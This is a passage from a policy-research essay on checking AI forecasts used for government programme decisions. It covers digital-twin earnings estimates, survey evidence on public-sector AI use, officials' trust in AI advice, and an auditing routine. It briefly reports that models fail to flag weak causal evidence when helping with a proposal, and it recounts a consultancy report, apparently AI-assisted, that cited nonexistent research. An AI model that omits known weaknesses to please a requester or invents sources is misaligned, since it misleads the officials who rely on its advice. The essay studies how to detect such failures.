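The errors are for yearly earnings two to five years after enrolment. A statistical test clearly rejects the idea that the twins have no bias. But they draw on far more people than the trials, so they have less chance error, which roughly offsets the bias. Larger samples cannot remove the $1,717 of bias.

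The 37 estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the trial results, which sounds more impressive than the dollar errors because the programmes' effects ranged from −$1,188 to $27,303. One digital-twin estimate has a margin of error of about $4,063 in either direction. It can identify a programme like Year Up, but it cannot distinguish a typical retraining course that adds $1,000 a year from one that adds nothing. A single trial of the usual size cannot distinguish them either.

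The method is most useful for following a programme over time. A trial of Year Up in 2013–14 found a gain of $9,627 a year, and the digital-twin estimate for the same trainees was $10,116. The researchers then estimated the gain two years after enrolment for people who enrolled in other years. The estimate rose from $5,198 in 2007 to $12,000 in 2017 and was $9,077 in 2022. In one city it more than tripled between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed at around $6,800. A local digital-twin estimate is more accurate than the old trial's average if the local effect differs from that average by more than $1,872, and the standard deviation of the effects across the nine trial sites was about $7,000.

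Chetty and colleagues also found that Year Up's earnings gains were larger in groups with higher early job placement. The average gain was $3,040 in groups where fewer than 31% of participants got a full-time job in the target industry within four months of finishing, and $10,163 in groups where at least 80% did. Stronger local job markets could explain part of this difference, but an official could monitor the placement rate years before the earnings data arrived.

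Officials who apply the method elsewhere have to assume that its bias there is similar to its bias in the 37 trials. This is plausible for other training courses that accept most applicants, but much less plausible for highly selective ones or for young people with no work history. Chetty also leads Opportunity Capital, an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so checks by researchers without such a stake would be valuable. Several state governments are already piloting the approach, according to Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works*.

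Digital twins are available only after people have taken the course, but they could make forecasts much easier to check. Even without a control group, a government could record a model's forecast before launching a course and compare it with a digital-twin estimate a few years later.

### How governments use AI for policy evidence

Public employees have adopted AI faster than their employers have. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. Of these workers, 68% had used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, at work. In the EU countries, 65% had used it, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. More than half of the generative AI users used it to help write or review reports.

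These figures probably overstate use, because the respondents came from an online survey platform and may be unusually comfortable with technology. More than half worked in education or healthcare, so the survey provides little evidence about policy advice. It does suggest that AI can influence an official report without anyone deciding that it should.

Some departments use AI more deliberately, to summarize research. *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Iliescu and Pawelek, 2025) describes such work at the UK Department for Business and Trade. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares two reviews of how the spread of technology affects UK growth and productivity. One researcher used AI tools and checked their output, and another used none. The AI-assisted review took 23% less time, but its first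 draft was less fluent and needed more revision. With only one researcher on each side, the difference could easily be due to the researchers rather than the tools.

Avis et al. (2026) tested chatbots, research assistants and systematic review tools on 19 research products for development and diplomacy officials. The tools were promising in the early stages of research, but of limited use for complex, multi-part questions. Questions about whether to fund a programme are often of this kind.

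The best-known failure is a 2025 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government about the country's welfare compliance system. It cited research that does not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. Public scandals are a poor guide to how often AI has misled policymakers, because anyone can catch a false reference by looking it up, but not a forecast that is double the true value.

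Other alleged failures are harder to establish. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, discusses the US tariffs of April 2025, whose numbers were so strange that some people suspected a chatbot had suggested the formula. Nobody has proved this, so it should not count as a documented case. Better records would help, but the OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* reports that few governments systematically measure the performance or effects of their generative AI.

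### How officials respond to AI advice

How much officials trust a forecast affects whether an accurate one helps and how much damage a bad one does. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli et al., 2025) is the registered design for the most relevant experiment, which asked Italian policymakers to choose between ways of producing a summary of scientific evidence. Each participant made eight choices between two summaries, which could come from experts, AI, or AI with expert review, and which also differed in price and delivery time. The AI version could arrive in a day for €250, while the expert version took at least two weeks and cost at least €1,000.

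Burlacu reports in *GenAI* that the 813 policymakers studied strongly disliked summaries produced by AI alone, even after taking the savings into account. At a given price and delivery time, they preferred AI with expert review to either alternative. They were more willing to accept AI when the model was described as validated, meaning that its output had been compared with that of human experts.

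These choices were hypothetical, and they reflect what policymakers want, not what works. Reviewers can miss errors, as the economists did with the false findings in the *EconCausal* test. The validation was also only a line in the description. If a label alone increases trust, governments should require suppliers who use it to publish the test results.

Public managers may give AI advice considerable weight. In *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 managers gave equal weight to AI and human advice about job candidates, and they may have given the AI more when reminded that discrimination in hiring is illegal. But choosing a candidate is quite different from choosing a policy, and managers may see AI as a protection against bias in hiring but not in policy decisions.

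People may also be slow to change their minds. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that participants, who were not officials, were slow to respond to AI advice, and that their response depended on whether it confirmed what they already believed. If officials mostly accept forecasts that agree with them, the forecasts will raise their confidence without changing many decisions. Such forecasts would be worth almost nothing by the calculation at the start of this section.

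A trial in Sri Lanka will test AI advice in a real government. de Silva et al. (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, plan to give about 30 officials access to an AI platform for searching policy documents and evaluations, and compare them with 30 others. Access lasts until September 2027, and the trial is due to end in January 2028. The trial can reliably detect only large effects, of at least 0.73 standard deviations, and its main outcomes are attitudes and self-reported practice. The researchers will also examine how policy documents use evidence, but they do not plan to measure whether the resulting policies are better.

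### A routine for checking the advice

An agency can first split each recommendation into the four parts from the first section: the effect, the cost, the judgment about who should gain, and the choice under uncertainty. A model can forecast the effect and the cost. A named official should set the value of the benefit and the acceptable risk, preferably before seeing the forecast, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to justify a favoured programme.

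The agency should then record the forecast and its 80% interval, along with the exact question, the model version, the documents supplied and the date. Officials should write down their own forecasts before they see the model's. Otherwise, the forecasts may agree only because the officials copied the model. The Department for Transport took a similar precaution when it evaluated an AI tool for analysing responses to public consultations. It compared the tool with human analysts in a blind test, and separately in a live pilot where reviewers could see and amend the tool's work. Agreement in the live pilot is weaker evidence, because a reviewer may leave a plausible mistake unchanged.

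Next, the agency should randomize part of the rollout. If places are limited, a lottery is also a fair way to allocate them. If everyone will eventually take part, the agency can draw lots to decide which offices start first. A staggered start measures the effect only until the last offices join, so the delay has to be long enough for the outcome to change.

Once results arrive, the agency should score the model against simple alternatives, such as a forecast of no effect, the average effect of similar programmes and the officials' own forecasts. It should score each policy area separately, since a model that forecasts information campaigns well may be poor at forecasting job training. This takes many trials. An agency would need about 60 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model's 80% intervals contain only 65% of results. At five trials a year, that would take twelve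 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Agencies would therefore have to pool their records and test new models on old questions, using only trials whose results those models could not have had access to.

The agency also needs someone to check the causal claims in the advice, because models that can identify weak evidence often fail to mention it when asked for help with a proposal. Okumura suggests giving this job to a separate AI system that did not write the proposal. That seems sensible, but Okumura has not tested it. The models did become cautious again when asked to reconsider, but that request came in the same conversation and had only one wording. An agency could test its auditor by mixing in proposals that rest on good randomized trials, since an auditor that objects to those as well is no use.

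Okumura recommends that people check causal claims too, and warns that organizations may otherwise excuse mistakes by claiming that "the AI decided". This warning is a prediction, not a finding of the experiment. The excuse would be harder to use if a named official signed off on each part of the recommendation.

### When the advice decides what gets tested

A model's record can look good because nobody tests the programmes it rejects. Suppose an agency is considering 100 programmes, of which 50 work. The model recommends 40, and 30 of those work. If the agency tries only these 40, it will find that the model was right 75% of the time. It won't learn that 20 of the 60 rejected programmes would also have worked, because the model's record would be the same if none of them did.

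If an agency runs trials only where the model is uncertain, as Vivalt suggests, it will not run the trials that would reveal when the model is confidently wrong about a type of programme. The value-of-a-trial formula has the same weakness because it relies on the interval that needs checking.

To avoid this, an agency can reserve part of its trial budget for programmes chosen at random, including some that the model rejected or rated with high confidence. In the example, it could run small pilots of 10 of the 60 rejected programmes. On average, three or four of them would work, and the agency could multiply the number of successes by six to estimate how many good programmes the model had rejected. With only 10 pilots the estimate would be rough, and much of the money would go on programmes that fail. But without these pilots, the record would cover only programmes selected by the model's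 advice.
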